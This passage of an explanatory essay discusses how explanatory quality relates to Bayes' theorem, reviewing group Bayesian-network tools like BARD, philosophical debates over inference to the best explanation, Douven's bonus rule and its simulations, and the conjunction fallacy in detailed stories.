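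Arguments can also supplement the table. In Arg-ACH, which Murukannaiah and colleagues tested on 20 students, users write down the premises behind their conclusions and answer critical questions about them. Dhami and colleagues report that students using Arg-ACH were more thorough and more explicit about their assumptions than those using ordinary ACH, but that it remains unclear whether the additions improve accuracy. *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* recommends separate steps, first using ACH or a Bayesian analysis to find the main hypotheses and then drawing an argument diagram for each one.

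### Building networks in groups

Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi (BARD) replaces the table with a Bayesian network that a group builds together. Nicholson (2020) and 15 co-authors designed it because existing software for such networks required a lot of training, gave little guidance and did not support group work. In the Delphi technique, people typically work out their own answers first, then revise them after seeing one another's answers and reasons. According to *BARD*, the project began in a programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, and was first intended for intelligence analysis.

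In the team's main trial, 256 people worked on three probability problems over five weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to a control group of 58 people who worked alone with ordinary office software and any pen-and-paper techniques they wanted. The BARD teams did better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. No experiment has found that ACH improves accuracy by nearly as much.

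However, unlike the control group, the BARD teams had a network, a group, online training and a template for their reports. The group could account for some of their advantage, since averaging alone had already reduced the British analysts' errors. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who built networks on their own with BARD also reasoned better than a control group, by about 0.8 standard deviations, so part of the advantage probably comes from the networks themselves.

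The problems that the BARD researchers wrote for the main trial contained tempting fallacies about probability and had answers that a correct network could calculate. Such problems suit a Bayesian method, as did the problem of the four tribes, which ACH users had no success with. The teams could find the information they needed to build a good network, whereas an analyst trying to predict India's nuclear test would have had to estimate how well India could hide its preparations. Nobody has shown that BARD makes estimates of that kind more accurate.

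## Where can explanatory quality enter Bayes' theorem?

An analyst who has to estimate how well India could hide a nuclear test has few records to consult, and will probably ask which story makes the most sense of what she knows. Philosophers disagree about whether a Bayesian may do that. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem in its usual form is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so a hypothesis can gain on its rivals only through its prior, P(H), or its likelihood, P(E | H). Anyone who thinks good explanations deserve more belief must account for explanatory quality in one of those terms or depart from the theorem, for instance by giving good explanations extra probability afterwards.

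The philosopher Peter Lipton called the quality of an explanation its "loveliness", to distinguish it from the explanation's probability. Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, illustrates the difference with solar eclipses. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so the two look the same size from Earth. A common cause of this match would be a lovelier explanation than coincidence, but coincidence is more probable, so loveliness can be at most one consideration among several.

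### Better explanations as better priors

In 2009, Michael Huemer and Jonathan Weisberg each put explanation into the prior. Huemer spreads probability evenly over the possible explanations. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias three times. If all eight sequences of heads and tails are equally probable, two heads in a row leave the probability of a third at 1/2, and nobody could learn anything from experience. But the bias explains the sequence. If every bias is equally probable instead, two heads raise the probability of a third to 3/4.

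Weisberg (2009), in *Locating IBE in the bayesian framework*, argues that inference to the best explanation (IBE) is harder to reconcile with subjective Bayesianism, which allows any consistent set of priors, than most philosophers think. He suggests reconciling IBE with Bayesianism through objectively correct priors, which explanatory considerations help determine.

The proposal is harder to defend for simplicity, the usual example of an explanatory virtue, than for the coin. If a story is simple because it needs fewer independent coincidences, the probability calculation already accounts for that, since two independent coincidences with a probability of 10% each have a joint probability of 1%. If it is simple in some other sense, someone has to show that the world tends to be simple in that sense. Lange (2020), in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not*, notes that philosophers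 have long struggled to show this without relying on experience.

Some virtues even count against a high prior. "Adam took the cup to pay his debts" explains more than "Adam took the cup", but it can't be more probable, because it adds a motive to the same claim. Bas van Fraassen generalised this, arguing that explanations add information and that adding information doesn't confirm anything. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, respond by comparing his argument with one for scepticism. The argument also applies less widely than it seems to, because a detailed story can easily be more probable than a rival story, even though it can't be more probable than a part of itself.

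### Explanation as a way of estimating

Lipton, Samir Okasha and Timothy McGrew let explanation affect both the prior and the likelihood, because people who can't calculate either can often judge an explanation. Suppose a surveyor finds a flooded cellar with a dry outer wall. She has no table showing how often a burst pipe leaves that wall dry, but she can picture the water running from the pipe to the drain, so she puts the probability of a dry wall given a burst pipe at 0.8. Rain coming in through the wall is unlikely to leave it dry, so she puts the probability of a dry wall in that case at 0.05. By thinking about mechanisms, she has reached a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the burst pipe.

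Okasha made a stronger claim, that a better explanation must have a higher prior, a higher likelihood or both. Lange has a counterexample. Jones has an infection, and the hypotheses are that he touched infected matter and that his blood contains antibodies:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of infection if true |
|---|---|---|
| He touched infected matter | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| He has antibodies | 0.1 | 0.4 |

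The antibodies do better on both counts, but they can't explain the infection because the infection causes them. Okasha could restrict his claim to hypotheses that would each explain the evidence, but the eclipses would still be a problem. This leaves the weaker claim that loveliness contributes something to one of the two terms, though other considerations can outweigh it.

The usual objection is that this makes explanation redundant, because someone who already had the probabilities 0.8 and 0.05 would gain nothing from picturing the water. That hardly matters to a surveyor who doesn't have them. A worse problem for her is that explanation may be an unreliable guide, since people can believe a good story over a true one, as in Bennett and Feldman's experiments.

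### A preference that emerges by itself

Henderson (2014), in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that Bayesians don't need explanation as a guide, because the better explanation tends to have the higher likelihood given priors they might well choose anyway.

The rivalry between Copernicus and Ptolemy shows how this can happen. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they stand opposite the Sun in the sky. If the planets circle the Sun, this follows from the geometry, because the Earth is then passing between the Sun and the planet. In Ptolemy's model, each planet rides on a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth, and the pattern appears only if every small circle turns in step with the Sun. Suppose 1 in 100 of the possible speeds would produce the pattern, all speeds are equally probable, and the physics of the day favours Ptolemy by 5 to 1. (The figures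 are only illustrative.)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ptolemy, speeds left open | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Ptolemy, speeds fixed to fit | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

Copernicus comes out ahead by 20 to 1 without any bonus for the quality of his explanation. This result depends on spreading the probability over all the speeds. An astronomer who was 90% sure from the start that the circles turn in step would give Ptolemy a likelihood of about 0.9, and Ptolemy would come out ahead instead.

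Lange uses the last two rows to argue against Lipton, Okasha and McGrew, and the argument applies to Henderson too. Both versions of Ptolemy's model have the same defect, a suspicious coordination that nothing explains, but it lowers the likelihood of one version and the prior of the other. Lange accepts that the answer is right but thinks that the same reason should enter the theorem in the same place. This is a fair complaint if the aim is to understand why scientists preferred Copernicus, but it doesn't matter to someone who only needs the odds, which are 20 to 1 either way.

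### Does it help to know that a hypothesis would explain the evidence?

Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, deny that explanation does any work of its own. Let X be the statement that H would explain E if both were true. Their thesis is

P(H | E and X) = P(H | E)

Once someone knows the evidence (E), learning that the hypothesis (H) would explain it (X) shouldn't change her confidence in H. In technical terms, E screens off X from H.

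Their example is smoking, and a later version adds numbers. In a large random sample of people over 50, 30% had smoked heavily before 50. Among those who got lung cancer after 50, 70% had. Joe, who was not in the sample, gets lung cancer, so the probability that he had smoked heavily rises from about 30% to about 70%. Suppose we then learn that his smoking, if he did smoke, would explain his cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene causes both the craving for cigarettes and the cancer, in which case smoking would not explain the cancer. But the 70% came from counting people, and the count is the same whether smoking or the gene causes the cancer.

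In *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* (2017), Roche and Sober make the point with an example that doesn't rely on a sample. Jack has one copy of a rare gene, and Jill is either his full sister or his daughter. Either way, the probability that she has the gene is 0.5. If we learn that Jack's gene would explain hers, we know that she is his daughter, but the probability that she has the gene is still 0.5.

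They extend the argument to priors. A prior is often the posterior from an earlier update, so if explanatory quality made no difference to that update, it makes no difference to the prior. Before there is any evidence, nobody can say whether "Joe smoked heavily" explains a lot or nothing, because that depends on whether he gets cancer.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that one example about frequencies doesn't settle other cases. They argued that Newton's theory gained support by explaining the orbits of the planets, though there is no sample of theories from which to calculate a frequency. Roche and Sober answered in *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014) that the support comes from the theory logically implying the observations. Suppose a theory with a prior of 0.1 implies an observation that had a probability of 0.2. Making the observation raises the theory's probability to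 0.5. If we then raised it again because the theory explains the observation, we would be using the same implication twice.

McCain and Poston's main reply was that explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change with new evidence. Tom and Sally see ten balls drawn from an urn, five red and five blue, and both put the probability that the next is blue at 0.5. Only Sally knows that these balls explode unless an urn holds equal numbers of each colour. The balls go back into the urn, and the next ten drawn are all blue. If Tom began by treating every mixture as equally probable, he should now raise his probability for blue to about 0.73, while Sally should keep hers at 0.5.

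Roche and Sober said that Sally doesn't change her belief because she knows the numbers are equal, and that calling this an explanation adds nothing. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* (2017), replied that knowing the cause is having the explanation. They described the screening-off test as "a prohibition against counting the same facts twice". That is good advice, but it doesn't show that explanatory facts have no evidential weight when they are first counted. Both sides agree about what Sally should believe, so this part of the dispute is largely about whether to call her knowledge an explanation.

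Explanation may also have a role outside the theorem, through resilience. The preprint *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* uses Bayes' theorem for the probabilities and explanation to help determine when a high probability amounts to belief. It rejects the Lockean thesis, that people should believe whatever is probable enough, for a Humean thesis that the high probability must also be stable.

### Explanation behind the probabilities

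Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, challenges the smoking example by arguing that explanatory relations help to fix the conditional probabilities themselves. Suppose that smoking and cancer have no explanatory connection, meaning that neither ever causes the other and they have no common cause. Then the correlation in the sample was a fluke, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for Joe. His cancer would leave the probability that he smoked at 30%. The sample supports a higher probability only because it supports some explanatory connection.

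A small calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the right figure is 70% with a connection and 30% without one, and that Joe's cancer doesn't itself affect how sure we are of a connection. Someone who is 50% sure should say

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

and learning that there is a connection raises this to 0.7. Someone whom a huge sample has made 99% sure should already say 0.696, so the same discovery adds almost nothing.

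Roche and Sober replied to this argument in 2017. They imagined that British bread prices and Venetian sea levels have both risen steadily for two centuries. On days when bread costs more than average, the sea is usually higher than average too, and this is not a coincidence, although neither affects the other. Climenhaga had already considered this case and answered that the price of bread is evidence about the sea level only because it is evidence about the date. Roche and Sober also found a gap in his proof. He inferred that smoking causes cancer from the premise that the two are somehow connected, but Fisher's gene could connect them even if smoking never causes cancer. And when he added the assumption that only smoking could have given the person cancer, he already made it certain that the person smoked, so the explanation could not raise the probability any further.

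These replies weaken the proof more than the idea behind it. Climenhaga himself accepts that both probabilities approach the observed frequency as the sample grows, so the two sides hardly differ about Joe. They differ when data are scarce, which is when people mostly resort to scenarios.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge* (2019), Roche and Sober narrow their earlier claim, saying only that screening off happens in many realistic cases with frequency data and allowing for exceptions. They also give a stronger example, in which a patient has two symptoms that lupus would explain together, or that flu and the rare Bloom's disease would explain separately. Frequency data give each explanation a prior of 0.5% and a posterior of 9%. Lupus is the more unified explanation, but it would be a mistake to put it above 9% for that reason. This seems right, and it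 counts against treating unity as a merit regardless of the subject.

Lange's best counterexample is about a burglary. Investigators find a single blond hair in a robbed safe, and one of the suspects, Jones, is blond. They then learn that if Jones was the robber, the hair is his. Roche and Sober objected that this information only rules out one way for Jones to be guilty, namely that he robbed the safe and the hair came from someone else. Lange replied that it also raises the probability that the hair came from the robber, whoever that was. Suppose the only other suspect is the brown-haired Smith, the two were equally suspect before the hair was found, and half of all stray hairs are blond. The probability that Jones is guilty is then 75% if there is a 50% chance that the hair came from the robber, and 95% if there is a 90% chance.

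The explanatory link between the hair and the robbery has a large effect here, but it works through an ordinary belief about where hairs come from. Roche and Sober conclude from such dependence on background beliefs that explanation has no special role. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, replies that the background beliefs can themselves be about explanations. In the 1760s, Joseph Priestley knew that a charged hollow conductor exerts no electric force on objects inside it. A hollow sphere of matter likewise exerts no gravitational force inside, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley inferred that electricity obeys the same law. His inference rested on the expectation that similar facts have similar explanations, not on a sample of forces. If he was 60% confident in that expectation and would otherwise have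 given the law a probability of 20%, he should have given it a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%.

Lange adds that nobody could learn from observation without some beliefs about explanations, since trusting our eyes involves beliefs about why they were accurate before. He offers this as one possible account, which rests on a demanding theory of perception that he doesn't fully defend.

Even if Roche and Sober are right, explanation and Bayes' theorem may be compatible, as Cabrera argues in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*. Roche and Sober's own comparison with a barometer supports this. Air pressure screens off the barometer reading from the coming storm, but the reading is still useful to someone who can't measure the pressure any other way. Roche and Sober reply that inference to the best explanation is supposed to be a fundamental theory of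 evidence, not an instrument, but Lipton's proposal only requires it to be an instrument. *Confirmation by Explanation* (Tešić, Eva and Hartmann, 2017) goes further and sets out Bayesian conditions under which explanatory considerations significantly boost the best explanation.

### Counting quality twice

The warning about using the same facts twice applies to any method that scores scenarios for quality and also gives them probabilities. In the astronomical example, an analyst can count the suspicious coordination against Ptolemy in either the likelihood or the prior, but not both. If she lowers the prior to 0.005 because the speeds need adjusting, and also uses the likelihood of 0.01, the odds against Ptolemy go from 20 to 1 to 2,000 to 1.

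What a quality score can safely do depends on which proposal is right:

| Proposal | Where quality enters | Use of a separate quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Huemer, Weisberg | The prior | To set the prior, and nothing afterwards |
| Lipton, Okasha, McGrew | Estimates of the prior and the likelihood | To estimate either term, but not both for the same reason |
| Henderson | The likelihood, given suitable priors | To check the calculation |
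| Climenhaga, Lange | Beliefs about explanatory connections | To find connections that need a probability of their own |
| Roche and Sober | Nowhere, in many cases with frequency data | None in those cases |

A judge using Vlek's networks could easily count plausibility twice. A scenario's plausibility already sets its prior in these networks, so a judge who raises the posterior because the scenario is plausible counts it again.

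But this is a mistake only if plausibility has already affected the prior. In the case of the man accused of helping to move a body, Vlek and colleagues gave every scenario the same prior, and their network made the story that he carried the body about 1.8 times as probable as the one about the blanket. A judge who thought the first story only half as plausible as the second before hearing any evidence would be wrong to leave that judgement out. Including it halves the ratio, which makes the blanket story slightly more probable.

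Other scores overlap with the likelihoods. A scenario that covers more of the evidence usually makes that evidence more probable, so a bonus for coverage repeats information already in the likelihoods. The overlap is complete under Günther and Friedrich's purely probabilistic definitions.

An analyst can guard against double counting by writing down which number each merit of a story changed, and why. If a merit changed no number but she still wants it to count, she should either revise a number or admit that she is using a rule other than Bayes' theorem.

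## Should the best explanation receive extra probability?

One rule that departs from Bayes' theorem gives the best explanation a bonus. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), described the idea in order to attack it, and the philosopher Igor Douven later made it precise and defended it. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, starts like a Bayesian by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. He then adds a fixed bonus to the result for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, or splits the bonus if several tie. Finally, he rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

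new P(H) = [P(E | H) × P(H) + bonus for H] / total of the same quantity for all hypotheses

With a bonus of zero, this is Bayes' theorem. Suppose a coin has a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of landing heads, all three are equally probable, and it lands heads once. The third hypothesis explains the result best, because it makes heads most probable. A bonus of 0.1 has this effect:

| Chance of heads | Prior × likelihood | Bayes | With bonus, before rescaling | Bonus rule |
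|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.58 |

When the best explanation gets a bonus, its final probability depends on how the observer describes the evidence. Suppose the coin lands heads five times in ten. Bayes' theorem gives a 68% probability that the coin is fair. If the observer records only the number of heads and adds the bonus once, she gets 82%. If she records the exact order of the results, the evidence is much less probable under every hypothesis, so the same bonus has a much larger effect and she gets 99.8%. Douven's simulations settle the choice of description by updating after every toss, but the evidence in a murder case doesn't divide naturally into such units.

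The answer also depends on how she divides up the hypotheses. Suppose the coin is silver with a 0.8 chance of heads, silver with a 0.1 chance, or gold with a 0.6 chance, all equally probable, and it lands heads. The first silver coin is the best of the three explanations, and the bonus rule makes gold 33% probable. But if she asks only which metal the coin is made of, gold is the better explanation, since heads has a probability of 0.6 with gold and 0.45 with silver. The rule then makes gold 50% probable. Climenhaga, in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent* (2017), objects to non-Bayesian versions of the inference because they can lead to such inconsistencies. A defender can use a single list of hypotheses, but then has to justify choosing it.

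### A sure loss

Van Fraassen's own argument, which he took from the philosopher David Lewis, is about money. A man called Peter is going to toss a die whose chance of landing on an ace is 0.1, 0.2 or any other tenth up to 1, all equally probable. By Bayes' theorem, four aces in a row would make a fifth 87% probable. But a preacher has persuaded Peter to favour good explanations, so after four aces he will put the probability at 90%. A friend who knows this sells him three bets at prices that Peter considers fair:

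| Bet pays | If | Probability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | The first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | 0.0325 | $325.05 |
| $1,300 | The first four tosses are not all aces | 0.7467 | $970.67 |
| $300 | The first four tosses are all aces | 0.2533 | $76.00 |

Peter pays $1,371.72 in total. If the first four tosses are not all aces, he collects $1,300 and has lost $71.72. If they are all aces, he collects $300 and still holds the first bet, which now pays $10,000 if the next toss is not an ace. He thinks this is only 10% probable, so he agrees to sell the bet back for $1,000. He has again received $1,300 and lost $71.72.

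Peter loses money because he sells that bet for $1,000 after four aces, when by the probabilities he started with it would be worth about $1,283. The other two bets make his loss the same whatever happens. The friend knows no more about the die than Peter does.

This works only because Peter committed himself to a rule in advance. Van Fraassen thinks that someone who makes up her mind when the evidence arrives can rationally adopt a bold new hypothesis, and that nobody could plan a series of bets against her. So he doesn't think everyone must always follow Bayes' theorem.

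Douven rejects the assumption that a rational person accepts every bet that seems fair when offered. If Peter looked ahead, he would see where the bets lead and refuse the first three. Douven therefore thinks that an updating rule can be judged only together with rules for making decisions. Looking ahead does save Peter's money, but if his way of updating were a good one, it would be odd that he has to turn down bets he considers fair because he expects to misuse them later.

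In 1999, Douven also proposed changing the prior so that Bayes' theorem gives the same results as the bonus rule. This is possible, but in the example of the three coins, an observer who thinks heads and tails are equally probable overall would have to expect the 0.75 coin to land heads 81% of the time, which contradicts what she knows about the coin.

His other reply is that a drawback doesn't make something irrational if the benefits outweigh it. For example, people knowingly pay more to eat at a restaurant than at home. This seems right, and it means that the argument about bets can't settle the matter unless we also consider the benefits of giving the best explanation extra probability.

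### Faster or more accurate?

Douven has speed in mind as the benefit. He simulated a coin whose chance of heads could be any of eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two observers started by treating all eleven values as equally probable and updated after every toss. One used Bayes' theorem, and the other used it with a bonus of 0.05 for the value closest to the proportion of heads so far. For each value, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when each observer first became more than 90% sure of the true value, and when she became that sure and remained so.

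The observer with the bonus was significantly faster by both measures, except when the chance of heads was 0.1 (or, by symmetry, 0.9). She also took more risks. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the bonus has a 75% chance of going to a false hypothesis, because the coin often doesn't land heads exactly five times.

Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, a penalty that adds up the squared errors:

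penalty = (1 − probability of the true hypothesis)² + sum of (probability of each false hypothesis)²

The observer with the bonus had a slightly higher average penalty for most coins, but none of the differences was statistically significant. We can conclude little from this, because even a tiny real difference would become significant with enough runs of the simulation.

Speed is also a poor test by itself. A third observer might wait for ten tosses, become certain of whichever value matches the proportion of heads, and never change her mind. When she is right, she reaches the right value by the tenth toss, well before either of the others usually would. But with a fair coin, she is permanently wrong three times out of four.

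Bayesians have a general argument about accuracy. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that a person's own prior always expects Bayes' theorem to give the most accurate results of any updating rule. The proof works for the Brier score and for every other "strictly proper" measure, meaning one by which people always expect to do best if they report their real probabilities. These are the penalties in the first example, after the coin lands heads:

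| True chance of heads | Probability by Bayes | Penalty with Bayes | Penalty with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Weighted average | | 0.611 | 0.622 |

The bonus helps half the time and costs slightly more than it gains overall.

Douven answers that people want actual rather than expected accuracy, and that the expectation is calculated from probabilities they are about to give up. But people can aim at actual accuracy only by using the probabilities they have. Someone who thinks those probabilities underrate good explanations can build that into her prior, as several of the proposals for reconciling explanation with Bayes' theorem recommend. Douven also objects that the proof covers only the next update. This objection no longer stands, because later versions of the theorem cover any number of updates and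 allow people to care more about accuracy at some times than at others.

In later simulations, Douven found that the bonus rule was the more accurate of the two in most runs, but its advantage in those runs was usually smaller than its disadvantage in the others. He thinks it reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Few people would apply that reasoning to money and accept a gamble that wins £1 nine times in ten and loses £20 the tenth time. According to Davey's review of Douven's book *The Art of Abduction*, its basic idea is that avoiding sure losses and minimising inaccuracy are only some of the virtues an updating rule can have.

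Another theorem does not rely on expectations. It adds the accuracy of a person's prior to the accuracy of her later probabilities. If she plans to update by anything other than Bayes' theorem, some other prior, updated by Bayes' theorem, would have had a higher total accuracy whatever the truth turned out to be. This is harder for Douven to answer, because even people who care more about some outcomes than others should avoid an option that is worse in every case. He does question whether the Brier score is the right measure of accuracy, since he thinks the choice depends on practical concerns. But the theorem holds for any continuous, strictly proper measure, so he would need a reason to use a measure that lacks one of those properties.

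### Simulations in which the bonus wins

Douven argues that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation, and he tested this with simulated doctors in an intensive-care unit. A patient's risk of death rises while test results come in one at a time. A doctor intervenes once she is more than 90% sure of a diagnosis. The right treatment lowers the risk, and a wrong one raises it.

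Douven began with 200 doctors, of whom 50 used Bayes' theorem and 50 used the bonus rule. The other 100 used two variants in which the bonus is proportional to a hypothesis's ordinary Bayesian score and to how well it explains the evidence. Each doctor treated 100 patients. Douven then kept the half whose patients had the best chances of survival, added a copy of each, and continued the process for 100 generations. He repeated all of this 100 times.

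The Bayesians always died out. Most of the doctors left at the end used the fixed bonus, but its average size had dropped from about 0.125 to about 0.01. Larger fixed bonuses did so badly in the early generations that the doctors using the fixed bonus sometimes died out too. By the end, these doctors were saving 14 more patients per 10,000 than doctors using one of the proportional rules, and 24 more than those using the other.

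However, every doctor in the simulation had to wait until she was 90% sure of her diagnosis before acting. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of death, which the right treatment would cut to 15% and a wrong one would raise to 65%. A doctor who is 80% sure of her diagnosis could reduce the risk to 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 65% = 25% by acting at once. In the simulation, she has to wait while the patient gets worse, and a bonus for the best explanation gets her past the threshold sooner. A Bayesian free to choose the best moment to act would on average do at least as well as any of the others with the same information. Douven cites research showing that real doctors do use thresholds, so a small bonus might help a doctor who can't change hers, though lowering the threshold would be the more obvious remedy.

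The bonus also did well in groups. In *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017), Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated people who update on their own evidence and then average their probabilities with those of others who roughly agree with them. For most possible biases of the coin, some version of the bonus rule ended up more accurate than Bayes' theorem.

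But averaging also departs from Bayes' theorem. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that raises her probability to 75%. Their average is still 75%. A Bayesian who learned of the other person's evidence would multiply the likelihood ratios, 3 × 3, and reach 90%. Averaging makes the group too cautious, and the bonus offsets some of that caution.

Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* (2019), tested observers who watch a coin in poor light and can't be sure how it landed. The Bayesian observer used Jeffrey conditionalisation, which works out the posterior for heads and the posterior for tails and averages them according to how probable each result now seems. The other observer added a bonus of 0.1. The researchers ran 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses:

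| | Jeffrey conditionalisation | Bonus rule |
|---|---|---|
| First became 95% sure of the truth | 16% | 49% |
| First became 95% sure of a falsehood | 24% | 30% |
| Never became 95% sure of anything | 60% | 20% |
| Average Brier penalty after 100 tosses | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average Brier penalty after 1,000 tosses | 1.06 | 0.02 |

These are large differences, and an observer who ignored every toss would have had a penalty of only 0.91. But the Bayesian was following bad instructions. If the light makes her 80% sure of each result, then after many heads she comes to expect heads 80% of the time, after which she learns nothing from another head. In real life, someone who already expected heads and then saw what looked like heads would be more than 80% sure. The observers' best guess was also right every time, though they were never certain. The bonus depended on those guesses, so it used much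 better evidence than the observers' stated confidence implied.

In all three settings, the Bayesian's handicap came from a fixed threshold, averaging, or too little confidence in good evidence, not from Bayes' theorem itself. Real people may have a similar handicap. In the Canadian experiment with gang members and street artists, participants changed their minds far too little. Douven describes a study he ran with Jonah Schupbach in which people watched ten balls come out of one of two urns and judged which urn it was. Their ratings of how well each urn explained the draws helped to predict their probabilities, even after the researchers allowed for the correct answers. People who gave more weight to explanation also tended to be more accurate. Giving weight to explanation might therefore correct some of people's usual caution, although this study can't show that it does.

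De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) extended the comparison from coins to agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. They used both approaches to find out which settings of a model best fit the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, revised in June 2025, groups their results with those in which an explanationist rule approaches the truth faster.

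### The best of a bad lot

All these simulations include the true hypothesis from the start. Van Fraassen's other objection is that real investigators can't count on this, so the best explanation they have may be only "the best of a bad lot". An investigator who compares Adam with the caretaker can find out whose guilt better explains the missing cup. But to believe the better explanation, she also has to think that the thief is probably one of the two, and the comparison gives her no reason to think so.

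Van Fraassen considers the reply that people have a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answers that evolution selected for what helped our ancestors survive, which doesn't guarantee success with new theories. Another reply is that people often have to choose from the hypotheses they have. But being forced to act on a hypothesis is different from believing it. A hiker may jump over a crevasse because a night on the mountain would probably kill her, even though she thinks she will probably fall.

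The philosopher Stathis Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the list of explanations considered. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) reply that van Fraassen only has to ask for a reason to think the truth is on the list, since anyone who says that the best explanation is probably true needs one. They are right about a general rule of inference, but in a particular case there may well be such a reason, for instance if only two people had a key.

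Some philosophers change the rule instead. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that nobody has a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. This avoids the objection, but the conclusion is too weak for a court that has to decide whether Adam did it.

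Lipton also suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", so that the list is certain to include the truth. But "neither Adam nor the caretaker took it" explains very little, so it will never be chosen as the best explanation, even if one of the many stories it covers is true.

Bayesians need the catch-all too. Park (2023), in *The Supremacy of IBE over Bayesian Conditionalization*, argues that the objection backfires and that nobody can apply Bayes' theorem without first inferring to the best explanation. That goes further than necessary, but P(E) does include the probability of the evidence under hypotheses nobody has thought of. Suppose two listed hypotheses have priors of 0.45 each and the catch-all has 0.1. The evidence has a probability of 0.02 under the first hypothesis and 0.001 under the second. The probability of the first hypothesis then depends heavily on how well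 the catch-all predicts the evidence:

| Probability of the evidence under the catch-all | First hypothesis, by Bayes | First hypothesis, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 68% |

The bonus makes the problem worse because it goes to a listed hypothesis even when the evidence suggests that the list is incomplete. In the last row, a bonus of only 0.01, which did best in the intensive-care simulation, raises the probability from 15% to 27%.

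A Bayesian at least knows which number she is missing. She might estimate the prior of the catch-all hypothesis from how often investigators of similar cases overlooked the true explanation. Its likelihood is much harder to estimate, as it was for the analyst of the simulated thefts who had never thought of the café. If the evidence is improbable under every listed hypothesis, the true one may be missing, but this sign is unreliable because detailed evidence is improbable even under the right hypothesis. For example, any exact sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a thousand. Without a good estimate for the catch-all, she can still report the likelihood ratio of 20 between the two listed hypotheses.

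## Does a coherent story deserve more belief?

An explanation can also gain more belief than it deserves because someone tells it in detail. As with Adam's debts, a claim with a motive added can't be more probable than the claim alone. The general principle is the conjunction rule, which holds because A is true whenever A and B both are:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged, however well the detail fits. Yet people often find the longer story more convincing. Philosophers who study whether people have good reason to do so use "coherence" to mean how well the parts of a story agree with or support one another. The hybrid theory uses the term more broadly, to include plausibility and completeness.

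### Forecasts with added detail

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people in 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half saw an event alone, and the other half saw it together with a possible cause. These are the average (geometric mean) estimates:

| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
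| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption drops by 30% | 0.36% |

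The flood question went to 245 students. The other two questions went to 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. They judged the invasion and the suspension together to be more than three times as probable as the suspension alone.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, even though the guess can only lower the case's probability.

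The causal connection seems to matter more than the presence of detail. When students were asked about a man chosen at random, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the age was that of a different, unrelated man.

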